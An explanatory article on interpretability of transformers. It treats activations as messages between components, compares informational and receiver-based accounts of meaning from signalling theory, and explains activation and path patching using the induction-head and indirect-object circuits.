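# Activations as messages: how to interpret what one part of a neural network passes to another

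## What are the senders, receivers and messages inside a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program made of many connected parts that gets its behaviour from training on examples. Each part takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it using weights, which are numbers set during training, and passes on a new list. The list a part produces for a given input is called an activation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, can ask what an outside observer could work out from an activation, and also what the next part of the network does with it. Asking the second question means treating the activation as a message from a sender to a receiver, which requires knowing what the parts are and how they connect.

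Most of this research concerns the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now use it.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the rows for the tokens in the text. Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and rows of 8,192 numbers, while Gemma 3 27B has about 262,000 tokens and rows of 5,376 (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*). The model then carries one vector, the same length as a row, for each token position through a stack of layers.

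Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Serret compares this to a database lookup, in which a query finds the entry with the matching key and returns the value stored there. A database needs an exact match, whereas a head returns a blend of all the values, with the most weight on those whose keys fit the query best. If $q_i$ is the query at position $i$ and $k_j$ the key at position $j$, the head computes the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ for every $j$, divides by a constant, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head's output at position $i$ is then

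$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $W_V$ is the value matrix and $W_O$ brings the result back to full length. In models that generate text, a mask sets the weight on later positions to zero, so information only travels forward through the text.

The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the activations of a large set of neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative values to zero, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original number of dimensions. Each neuron therefore takes its input along one direction in the vector space and adds its output along another. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) points out that this makes each individual neuron both a sender and a receiver. In the model of Vaswani and colleagues,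 the vectors had 512 numbers, each layer had eight heads of 64 dimensions, and each MLP had 2,048 neurons.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### The residual stream is a sum

Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector at a position. They add to it. The residual stream is this running vector, and "reading" from it means multiplying it by a matrix, while "writing" to it means adding a vector. At any point in the stack, the vector at a given position is

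$$x = e + \sum_c \Delta_c ,$$

where $e$ is the token's embedding (plus a vector marking the position, in models that use one) and $\Delta_c$ is what component $c$ wrote there. The sum runs over every component that has already acted. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give this as the standard account. It holds for individual heads as well as whole layers. Vaswani and colleagues join the outputs of a layer's heads end to end and multiply them by one large matrix, but cutting that matrix into blocks, one per head, and adding up the results gives the same answer.

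Now suppose a receiver reads with a matrix $R$. Because matrix multiplication distributes over addition,

$$R x = R e + \sum_c R\,\Delta_c .$$

The receiver's input splits exactly into one contribution from each named sender, such as "head 3 of layer 7". The embedding is the first sender and the unembedding is the last receiver, so the logits split the same way.

Running models complicate this picture because most rescale the vector just before each read, a step known as layer normalisation. For any one input, the rescaling mostly amounts to dividing by a single number, which leaves the proportions between senders unchanged, and Barez and colleagues absorb the rest of the step into neighbouring weights. But that number depends on all the senders together, so a very large write by one component shrinks the contribution of every other. The original 2017 transformer normalised after each addition,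 which rescaled the stream itself, so the plain sum describes it less well than it describes later models.

Researchers also make this split for their own analysis. The receiver gets only the total, so two sets of writes that add up to the same vector have the same effect on it.

An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. Each sender can't have its own orthogonal direction, so their messages overlap. Whatever a component writes stays in the stream until a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, including neurons whose output direction is nearly opposite to their input direction.

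### A write and a later read

If each word in the text "Mr Dursley smiled because Mr" is one token, a good guess for the next token is "Dursley". A transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs can make this guess in the following way, which Elhage and colleagues worked out from small models of this kind.

At every position, one head in layer 1 puts most of its attention weight on the previous position. So at position 2, where the token is "Dursley", it takes its value from "Mr" and writes the result into the stream. The vector at position 2 now contains the embedding of "Dursley" plus a component indicating that the previous token was "Mr".

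In layer 2, another head computes its query at position 5, the second "Mr", from the embedding of "Mr". Its key matrix reads the directions in which the layer 1 head writes, so the key at position 2 matches the query and the head attends there. Its value matrix reads the embedding of "Dursley" from position 2, and the head writes it into the stream at position 5. The unembedding converts this into a higher logit for "Dursley".

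Elhage and colleagues call the layer 2 head an induction head. They found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as expected if the mechanism needs a write followed by a read. As a hard test, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. They later corrected a plot that a software bug had distorted, and the corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also draw on a layer 1 head that attends to the last several tokens. The route through one previous-token head is therefore the simplest description of the mechanism.

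### Interpreting a vector by its effect on the receiver

In the example, the induction head's key matrix reads "the previous token was Mr" from the stream at position 2, which determines where the head attends, and its value matrix reads "Dursley" from the same position, which determines what the head copies. An observer could detect both facts in the vector at position 2, and perhaps many others, without learning which ones the head uses or for what.

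The proposal is to interpret a vector by how its receiver's output would change if the vector, or one sender's part of it, were different. Philosophers have a similar argument about whether a signal's meaning lies in what it correlates with or in how the receiver acts on it. On this view, changes to the vector that don't affect the receiver are not part of the message, and there can be many of them. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the stream has 768 dimensions, and a head's key, query and value matrices each map it down to 64. Ignoring normalisation, the vector can therefore change in at least 704 independent directions without affecting a given matrix's output.

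The arithmetic of the stream gives another reason to take this view. Elhage and colleagues note that if one rotated the whole vector space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. All the numbers in the activations would change, but the relation between what senders write and what receivers read would stay the same.

One drawback of the proposal is that an activation may have as many interpretations as it has receivers. A receiver's response also depends on whatever else reaches it at the same time, so a message's effect may differ from one input to the next.

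### From a running guess to a communication channel

The idea that parts of a network send each other messages through the residual stream comes largely from Elhage and colleagues. They called the stream a "communication channel" because it "doesn't do any processing itself" and all the layers communicate through it. They said that many of their mathematical observations had already appeared in earlier work, and they traced additive designs of this kind back to two older architectures, highway networks and LSTMs. Wang uses "channel" more narrowly and describes millions of channels inside one stream. In this narrower sense, a channel is the set of directions through which a particular sender can affect a particular receiver. Measuring such channels has become its own line of research.

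In an older view, layers refine a single estimate. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) proposed that blocks in highway and residual networks work in stages. The first block of a stage produces a rough estimate of a representation, and the later blocks improve it without changing the kind of representation. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) gave a formal version in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, in which each block tends to move the features in a direction that reduces the network's error. In their experiments, the first few layers mostly learned new representations and the higher layers mostly refined them.

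The two pictures imply different things about an activation halfway up the stack. If layers refine a guess, the activation is a draft of the final answer, and each write can be judged by how much it improves the draft. The Dursley example does not fit this picture well. At position 2, the model has to predict what comes after "Dursley". The note that the previous token was "Mr" may help little with that prediction, but it is essential to a different receiver three positions later. The same stream can, however, carry both a draft of the answer and material that only some later component uses, and the findings of Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that the mix changes with depth.

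### Models that no longer use a plain sum

Several large models from 2026 have changed the stream itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that replaces the single stream with several parallel ones. If $X_l$ stacks the streams before layer $l$, the update is

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l).$$

Here $A_l$ blends the streams into one input for the layer $F_l$, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output back over the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with each other. The entries of $B_l$ are nonnegative and each of its rows and columns sums to one, which keeps signals from growing too large over many layers. *GHC* (2026) describes a simpler variant without the mixing by $B_l$, which several other recent models use.

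Under these updates, the output of layer $k$ reaches a later layer $m$ multiplied by $A_m B_{m-1} \cdots B_{k+1} C_k$, which is a single number. A receiver's input is therefore still a sum over senders, but each sender's output is scaled by a factor specific to that receiver. The model computes this factor partly from the input, so it varies from token to token. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) warns that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not carry over directly to models of this type. Peng, Rai and colleagues trained such a model with 781 million parameters and found that streams with similar contents could differ in how much the model's predictions depended on them.

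Kimi (2026) describes a different change, called attention residuals, in Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Instead of adding earlier outputs uniformly, each part of a layer takes a weighted mixture of them, and training shapes the weights. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that this addresses a limit of ordinary streams, where the output of layer 3 is still in the sum at layer 30 but layer 30 cannot separate it from the rest. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) distinguishes a full version, which can select any earlier output, from a version that uses fewer resources by grouping outputs into blocks and selecting among block summaries. The choice of sender is an explicit step in the full version's computation, but in the block version, outputs within a finished block remain merged.

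### Three kinds of interface

Layers that pass messages over the residual stream all use the same channel, so any later component can read what an earlier one wrote. A single write may have hundreds of receivers or none. A message is a broadcast if many different receivers can use it.

An encoder sends information to a decoder over a dedicated link. In the translation model of Vaswani and colleagues, the encoder turns the source sentence into a sequence of vectors, one per token, and the decoder produces the translation. Every decoder layer has an extra attention step, called cross-attention, whose queries come from the decoder and whose keys and values come from the encoder's final output. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, and each of the six decoder layers applies its own matrices to the same encoder output. Some models that handle images also use cross-attention.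 Others use a connector, a small network that converts an image encoder's output into vectors of the same length as token embeddings. The connector is also a dedicated link, but its output enters the shared stream, where the language model processes it alongside the text.

In some agents and robots, one network, the planner, takes in the situation and produces a vector that represents a goal or the next step. Another network, the executor, turns that vector into actions, such as motor commands. The link is again dedicated, and often there is just one receiver. If the planner runs less often than the executor, a single message governs a whole series of actions while the executor's other inputs keep changing.

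## Is a message's meaning what it correlates with, or what the receiver does with it?

Suppose one part of a network writes the vector (2, 1, 5), whose coordinates track the number of people, places and dates that a text mentions. Two later parts, receivers A and B, each read it by taking its dot product with another vector. A uses (1, 0, 0) and gets 2. B uses (1, −2, 0) and gets 2 − 2 = 0. Neither receiver uses the third coordinate, but a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from an activation, recovers the number of dates every time.

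On the informational account, a message means whatever one can infer from it, so the vector means that the text mentions two people, one place and five dates. On the receiver-based account, a message means what its receiver uses it for. For A, the vector means "two people", and (2, 9, 0) would mean the same. For B, it means that there are exactly twice as many people as places, and (6, 3, 1) would mean the same. Neither receiver uses the dates, so they are not part of the vector's meaning on this account.

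B's output of 0 still has content, because a text with two people and two places would have given −2. That output alone doesn't determine the number of places, but together with A's output of 2 it does, since (2 − 0)/2 = 1. If A and B both feed a third component, then treating all three as one receiver gives a richer message than treating A or B alone as the receiver. A receiver-based interpretation therefore depends on where one draws the receiver's boundary. The dot products also only limit what A and B can use. If nothing A does next depends on its output of 2, then A has read the number of people without using it.

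### Meaning as information

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem" (quoted in Grim, St. Denis and Kokalis, *Information and Meaning*). His theory measures how much information a message carries. The usual view is that it does not specify what the information is about, but Isaac (2018) argues that it already contains an adequate notion of content.

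In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) measures the information in a signal by how far it changes the probabilities of states of the world. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) define a signal's informational content as the list of probabilities of each state given the signal. If four states are equally likely and the sender uses a signal only in the second, the signal's content is (0, 1, 0, 0). A signal that changes no probabilities has no informational content.

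Probes apply the same idea to activations. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts from the mutual information between a property $Z$ and an activation $h$,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's cross-entropy loss $L$ penalises it for giving the right answer a low probability. Its expected value can't fall below $H(Z \mid h)$, so the mutual information is at least $H(Z) - L$. For a yes-or-no property with even odds, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the property. A probe that fails shows much less, because a better one might succeed.

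A probe's success can also mislead, because activations preserve most of the information in the input and a powerful enough probe can compute the property itself. As a safeguard, Hewitt and Liang introduced a control task in which the same kind of probe is trained on labels assigned to words at random. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising the labels, so researchers prefer probes too limited to do that. Success with such a probe is better evidence that the information is easy to extract, but it doesn't show that any part of the network extracts it.

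### Signalling games

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis described a signalling game in which the receiver-based account can be stated precisely. A state is chosen at random, and only the sender sees it. The sender chooses a signal, and the receiver sees the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one correct act. Both players get the same positive payoff if the receiver chooses it and nothing otherwise. The signals have no meaning at the start. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

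One simple signalling game has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, with a payoff of 1 when the act matches the state. If the sender uses signal 1 in state 1 and signal 2 in state 2, and the receiver answers signal 1 with act 1 and signal 2 with act 2, they succeed every time. If either changed strategy alone, they would fail at least half the time, so these strategies form an equilibrium. Lewis called an equilibrium with perfect transmission a signalling system. This game has exactly one other, in which both players swap the two signals. Signal 1 then means state 2, so nothing about signal 1 itself determines what it means. The numbers in an activation are arbitrary in the same way, because the residual stream has rotational symmetry.

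The game also has equilibria in which the players communicate nothing. If the sender always uses signal 1 and the receiver always chooses act 1, they succeed half the time, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

If the sender distinguishes the states perfectly but the receiver picks the wrong act for each signal, the payoff is always zero. An observer who saw the signal could still infer both the state and the act with certainty, so the signal carries as much information as it does in a signalling system. Skyrms finds it natural to say that the players have not successfully transmitted the information. He counts transmission as successful when the receiver acts as it would if it had seen the state directly. Calcott, Pocheville and Griffiths (2020), in *Signals that make a difference*, also see a tension between his formal measure of information and the way he talks about signalling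 networks.

A meaning can arise without either player intending it. In one of Skyrms's learning models, the sender has an urn for each state, with balls that stand for signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls that stand for acts. Each draws a ball at random from the urn for the current state or signal, and after a success adds another ball of the same kind to that urn. In the two-state game with equally likely states, this process converges to a signalling system with probability one.

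Grim and colleagues got a similar result with neural networks. They placed small networks with random weights on a 64 by 64 grid, where food sources and predators wandered. Each network could open its mouth, hide, or make either of two sounds that its neighbours could hear. All of these actions used energy. After every 100 rounds, each network trained partly on the behaviour of its most successful neighbour, if that neighbour had outscored it. Communities emerged in which networks made one sound when fed and the other when hurt. They opened their mouths when they heard the first sound and hid when they heard the second. Networks received no reward for communication itself.

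### Content from what makes the response succeed

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, extends this approach to representations in general. On her account, the truth condition of a descriptive representation is what must hold for its user's response to do its job in the way it was designed to. This job is a proper function, roughly the effect that explains why things of that type keep being reproduced. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a beaver splashes its tail and nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helps only if there is danger, so the splash means danger at that place and time.

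A signal's content can differ from what the sender detects. A frog's visual system sends a signal when it detects small, dark, moving things, and the frog darts out its tongue. This helped the frog's ancestors because it caught food, so on Millikan's account the signal means "frog food". Content can also be an instruction. A hen's food call serves to bring her chicks to the food, and it works only if food is there, so Millikan gives it both a directive content ("come here and eat") and a descriptive one ("there is food here"). The vector that a planner passes to an executor may also need to be read as both an instruction and a description.

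Philosophers disagree about how much the receiver alone determines a message's meaning. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), Papineau holds that the behaviour of the monkeys that hear an alarm call determines the call's truth condition. Many readers attribute the same view to Millikan, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she rejects this reading and her later work gives the producer a larger role.

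Shea and colleagues turn the idea into a calculation. Their "functional content" exists only at an equilibrium that some selection process maintains, and only if the receiver responds differently to different signals. It measures how much each state contributes to keeping the players' use of a signal stable. When both players get the same payoff and the receiver answers signal $M$ with a single act $A$, each state $S_i$ gets the score

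$$x_i = P(S_i \mid M)\,\bigl(v(A, S_i) - v_0\bigr),$$

where $v(A, S_i)$ is the payoff of the act in that state and $v_0$ is the best average payoff available without signals. Negative scores become zero, and dividing by the total makes the scores sum to one.

In one of their examples there are three equally likely states but only two signals, with these payoffs:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
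| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the best arrangement, the sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2 and signal 2 in state 3, and the receiver responds to signal 1 with act 1 and to signal 2 with act 3. Without signals, the receiver does best by always choosing act 3, for an average payoff of 4. Signal 1 has the informational content (0.5, 0.5, 0), or "state 1 or state 2". But act 1 beats the baseline by 3 in state 1 and by 0 in state 2, so the signal's functional content is (1, 0, 0), or "state 1".

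Read literally, this makes signal 1 false whenever the state is 2, even though the players are doing as well as two signals allow. Shea and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, and they describe a later example as their first with false content. They also say that their formula is not definitive. The case of signal 1 gives some reason to prefer the informational reading when a sender has too few signals to distinguish every state.

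### Harding's criteria for representation

Harding brings these ideas to language models. She divides a model at some layer into an upstream system, which produces the activations, and a downstream system, which turns them into an output. The downstream system is the receiver. She proposes that a set of activations represents a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, if it meets three criteria:

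- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

She treats these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition. The test for Information is whether a probe can predict the property on examples it wasn't trained on.

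To test Use, a researcher removes the information about the property from an activation, leaves everything else in place, and checks whether the output gets worse. Because nobody knows how the downstream system decodes the property, Harding uses probes as stand-ins for it. She considers all the successful probes that are plausible models of how it might read the property, such as linear probes no larger than necessary. An intervention counts as an ablation if it makes every one of these probes less certain about the property, while probes for all other properties give nearly the same predictions as before.

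The output must also get worse in the way we would expect if the model had lost the ablated information. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and puts 99% on "is" and 1% on "are". If ablating the information about singular and plural changes this to 50% on each, the model was using that information. If the model instead puts 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", its answer may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

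To test for misrepresentation, the researcher does the opposite, shifting the probes' predictions towards the true answer and checking whether the output improves. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, correcting the activation to "noun" should raise the probability that the model gives to "grammatical".

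In the opening example, setting the third coordinate to zero removes the number of dates and leaves both receivers' outputs unchanged, so the property is decodable but unused. The test is harder to interpret when properties are correlated. Suppose that in every text the number of dates is twice the number of people plus one, as it is in (2, 1, 5). A probe can then decode the number of dates from the first coordinate, so deleting the third doesn't remove that information. Removing it completely requires changing the first coordinate, which also changes A's output. No experiment on these texts can show whether A uses the number of people or the number of dates. Harding accepts that in some cases of this kind there may be no fact about which property the activations represent.

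She offers these tests as an ideal for judging experiments and doesn't run them herself. Researchers commonly approximate them by training a linear probe, deleting the directions it reads, and repeating until no linear probe succeeds. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, who developed this method, found that a nonlinear probe could still recover the property afterwards. The deletion can also damage other properties that share those directions. As a check, Elazar and colleagues compared it with deleting the same number of random dimensions.

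If an experimenter deletes a decodable property and the model's behaviour stays the same, the model may not use the property, but there are other explanations. The receiver may decode it nonlinearly from what remains, a later backup mechanism may compensate, or the chosen inputs may not require the property. Unchanged behaviour is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the property only if the same deletion changes the output on inputs where the property should matter, or if nonlinear probes fail as well. Information can also be decodable but unused in vision-language models, some of which answer wrongly even though a probe can recover the visual evidence they needed. Activation patching, which swaps in an activation from another input, doesn't require training a probe, but it relies on its own assumptions.

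### Receivers that disagree

Receivers A and B extract different information from the same vector, so it has two meanings on the receiver-based account. Defenders of the account can accept this and always specify the receiver, as in "two people, for A". They must then give up the idea that each activation has a single meaning, though one interpretation is enough when many receivers respond to the same differences.

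Shea and colleagues discuss a harder case, where the sender and receiver have different interests. The sender sends the same signal in states 1 and 2, and the receiver's response benefits the sender only in state 1 and the receiver only in state 2. The signal then has a different functional content for each player and no shared one. One could treat "state 1 or state 2" as a single state, but Shea and colleagues have no rule for when to do this that would avoid making every ambiguous signal a perfect one. Parts of a network trained on one objective share a payoff, so this conflict is more likely between networks with separate objectives.

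A probe is like the eavesdroppers Skyrms describes, which pick up a signal and act on it with consequences only for themselves. A researcher usually trains the probe after the network is finished, so the probe's success did not shape what the sender writes. This is a reason not to count probes as receivers, and so not to count everything decodable as meaning. The argument depends on the message's history, and describing the receiver's current behaviour would not be enough to support it.

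### Messages that the receiver ignores or misuses

History also matters when a receiver ignores a message on one occasion or responds badly to it. If a message meant whatever the receiver did with it, a beaver that stayed on the surface after a splash would change what the splash meant. Millikan avoids this problem because, on her account, a function can fail, even most of the time. The eyeblink reflex goes off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. But if a receiver never responds differently to different signals, the signals have no functional content.

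Misrepresentation is a problem for the informational account. If small foxes sometimes trigger the activation that usually goes with cats, then it correlates with "cat or small fox", and on this account it is never wrong. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, tries to repair the account by assigning a signal the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which the sender uses different signals for different states. This repair depends on equilibria, which receiver-based accounts also rely on.

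Functional content allows for error more directly. Shea and colleagues describe males that signal their quality to females, who benefit only from mating with high-quality males. High-quality males always send a costly signal, low-quality males sometimes send it, and females accept it half the time. Half of these signals come from low-quality males, so the informational content is evenly split between high and low quality. But both sides do better than they would without signals only when the male is high-quality. The functional content is therefore "high quality", and the signal is false when a low-quality male sends it.

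It is less clear what plays the role of evolution in a language model. Training is the obvious candidate, but Harding points out that pre-training and later tuning have different objectives, and that it is uncertain whether learning from examples in a prompt should count too. She avoids the problem by letting the researcher specify the task. Whether a message is an error can then depend on that choice.

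Pietroski objects that receiver-based accounts can attribute the wrong content even when the history is clear. He imagines colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces an inner state in response to red. They enjoy the state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. Selection favours the mutation only because it helps them avoid the predators. On Millikan's account, the state is about the absence of predators, although it seems more natural to say that the creatures see red. The same question arises for a network whose sender detects one thing while its receiver succeeds because of another. Researchers can avoid having to choose by reporting both what the sender responds to and what makes the receiver's response succeed.

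### Effect without content

If a researcher adds an enormous random vector to the residual stream, normalisation shrinks every other message to nearly nothing and the model produces nonsense. The vector has a huge effect on its receivers without meaning anything.

Harding's requirement that the output change in an expected way excludes this case, because nonsense doesn't reflect uncertainty about any particular property. Functional content excludes it too, since the breakdown doesn't help sustain the receiver's way of responding. Such a vector is also off-distribution, which means the network would not produce it on any ordinary input. Harding warns that even moderate interventions can push activations away from their usual values, and that the effects can compound over later layers. As one remedy, she suggests judging an intervention by how it changes the predictions of each later layer,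 instead of by the model's final output.

This reply is limited because a researcher can only expect an effect if they already have a hypothesis about the property. Harding thinks some properties that models use will be "quite 'alien'" and won't reduce to existing concepts at first glance. An intervention on one of these could look like mere damage, so a change that nobody can explain is weak evidence that a message lacks content.

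### The same argument in neuroscience

Rorot (2025), in *Scale-Free Communication*, analysed how researchers use the word "communication" in a collection of over a million open-access articles. He found that they describe a shared structure of sender, receiver and signal at every scale from cells to whole organisms, but identify the meanings of signals differently at different scales.

The Transmitter's *It’s time to examine neural coding from the message’s point of view* argues that neuroscience concentrates too much on what neurons represent and too little on how messages travel. It cites a 1999 study in which Nádasdy and colleagues recorded neurons in the rat hippocampus, treated patterns of spikes as messages, and looked for the same pattern in one neuron after another. They found more than 50 sequences that recurred in a fixed order while the rats ran, such as from neuron 1 to neuron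 4 to neuron 3. They couldn't measure whether these neurons were connected, but they showed that the sequences were unlikely to have occurred by chance.

A complete map of the fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, shows the connections between neurons directly. Two neurons are about four synapses apart on average, and in simulations signals from any one sense could reach almost every neuron in the central brain. But a path between two neurons doesn't prove that they communicate, as The Transmitter notes.

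This argument is mostly about the routes signals take, and a pattern could recur in a second neuron without affecting what that neuron does next. Neuroscientists also lack an agreed definition of a message, and they find it difficult or impossible to follow a signal across several synapses. In an artificial network, researchers can record every activation, trace every connection, and replace a single message to see how its receiver responds.

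## How can one test what a receiver takes from a sender?

A researcher can test what a receiver takes from a message by replacing the message and observing what changes. Replacing it with zeros is simplest, but it removes everything the message carried, and later components may rely on the message's usual average value. Activation patching instead takes the replacement from the same model's run on another input, so it changes only the information that differs between the two inputs.

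### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". To find the activations responsible for the difference, a researcher can treat one prompt as clean and the other as corrupted:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
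2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one activation with its saved clean value, and let everything after it recompute.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean one.

A common measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Suppose it is 3.5 in the clean run, −1.5 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The normalised score is

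$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.5 - (-1.5)}{3.5 - (-1.5)} = 0.8,$$

so the patch restored 80% of the difference. Repeating this for every head and layer gives a map of where the model carries the information.

A patch can get a positive score without carrying the right information. The corrupted run favours "Paris", so a patch that merely damaged the model and left it with no preference would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately.

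The choice of corrupted prompt also determines which activations patching can find. Changing the landmark reveals activations that differ between landmarks, while translating the clean prompt into Italian reveals activations that carry information about the language. An activation that indicates "this is a statement about a location" is the same for the Colosseum and the Louvre, so patching it has no effect even if the model's output depends on it.

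Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the clean ones are necessary. The two tests can give different results. Suppose component C gives the right answer only if it gets the right message from both A and B. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour because B's message is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks it. If either message is enough for C, denoising A or B alone restores the behaviour, and noising only one of them doesn't break it.

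*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) applied both tests to recent open models working through logic problems. At each step, a model must choose a premise, decide whether to add another, and choose a rule. For each of these decisions, about 3% of the attention heads restored most of the clean behaviour under denoising and removed most of it under noising. The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers, and their contributions were more spread out.

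### Path patching

Activation patching changes what a sender passes to all its receivers at once, so it measures the sender's total effect, which can differ greatly from its effect through one receiver. Suppose head S adds 5 to the right answer's logit, and a later head M reads S's output and subtracts 3, for a net contribution of 2. On the corrupted input both heads add 0, so noising S lowers the net contribution from 2 to 0, a total effect of −2. If only the output layer received the corrupted message while M still received the clean one, the net contribution would fall to −3, a direct effect of −5. If only M received the corrupted message, it would rise to 5, an effect of +3. The effects through the two routes add up to the total here (−5 + 3 = −2), but they may not when components respond nonlinearly.

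Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to measure one route at a time. It takes four passes through the model:

1. Run the model on the original input and save every activation.
2. Run it on the other input and save every activation.
3. Run it on the original input with the sender's output from the other input, and freeze every other attention head at its original output. Record what the receiver now gets, such as its query.
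4. Run it on the original input once more, change only the receiver's query to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.

The change in the final output shows how much the receiver's use of that sender matters. Freezing the other heads in the third pass prevents the change to the sender from reaching the receiver through them. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute, so the effects they call "direct" include those that pass through MLPs.

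*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of paths. The researcher specifies which paths should matter, feeds a different input to all the others, and measures how much the output changes. The paper tested the simplest account of induction heads, the one in the Dursley example, on a two-layer model without MLPs. The paths in that account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. Several first-layer heads also attend to their own position and so pass on a transformed copy of the token there. Adding those paths and narrowing what the previous-token head could read raised the figure to 48.6%. The simple account describes a real mechanism but omits much of what the receiver uses.

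### Attribution patching

Patching each component separately requires a separate run for each, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients. If $a$ is an activation in the run that the researcher wants to patch, $a'$ its value in the other run, and $m$ the measured output, then

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a m(a).$$

A single backward pass gives the gradient for every activation, so the whole map costs two forward passes and one backward pass.

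The estimate is exact when the output depends linearly on the activation, but can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose $m = \max(0, a - 1)$ and the patch changes $a$ from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is 0. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such approximations to speed up searches in large models. Actual patches can then confirm the components the search finds.

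### Who sends what in the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to study how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. For the other input in path patching, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurred twice.

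They worked backwards from the output. With the logits as the receiver, they found three heads that strongly favour "Mary". These "name movers" attend to "Mary" from the final "to" and copy the name they attend to. With the name movers' queries as the receiver, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8, which they named S-inhibition heads because they turn the name movers' attention away from the subject, "John". They then traced the S-inhibition heads' values back to heads that act at the second "John". The main messages are:

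| Sender | Position where it writes | Receiver | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The token after the first "John" | Keys of the induction heads | The previous token was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads and induction heads | The second "John" | Values of the S-inhibition heads | This name has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | The final "to" | Queries of the name movers | Avoid that position, and avoid "John" |
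| Name movers | The final "to" | Output layer | "Mary" |

To separate the two parts of the S-inhibition heads' message, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Some alterations swapped the positions of the two names in the first clause, and others changed which name was repeated. The logit difference after each replacement was:

| | Original position | Inverted position |
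|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
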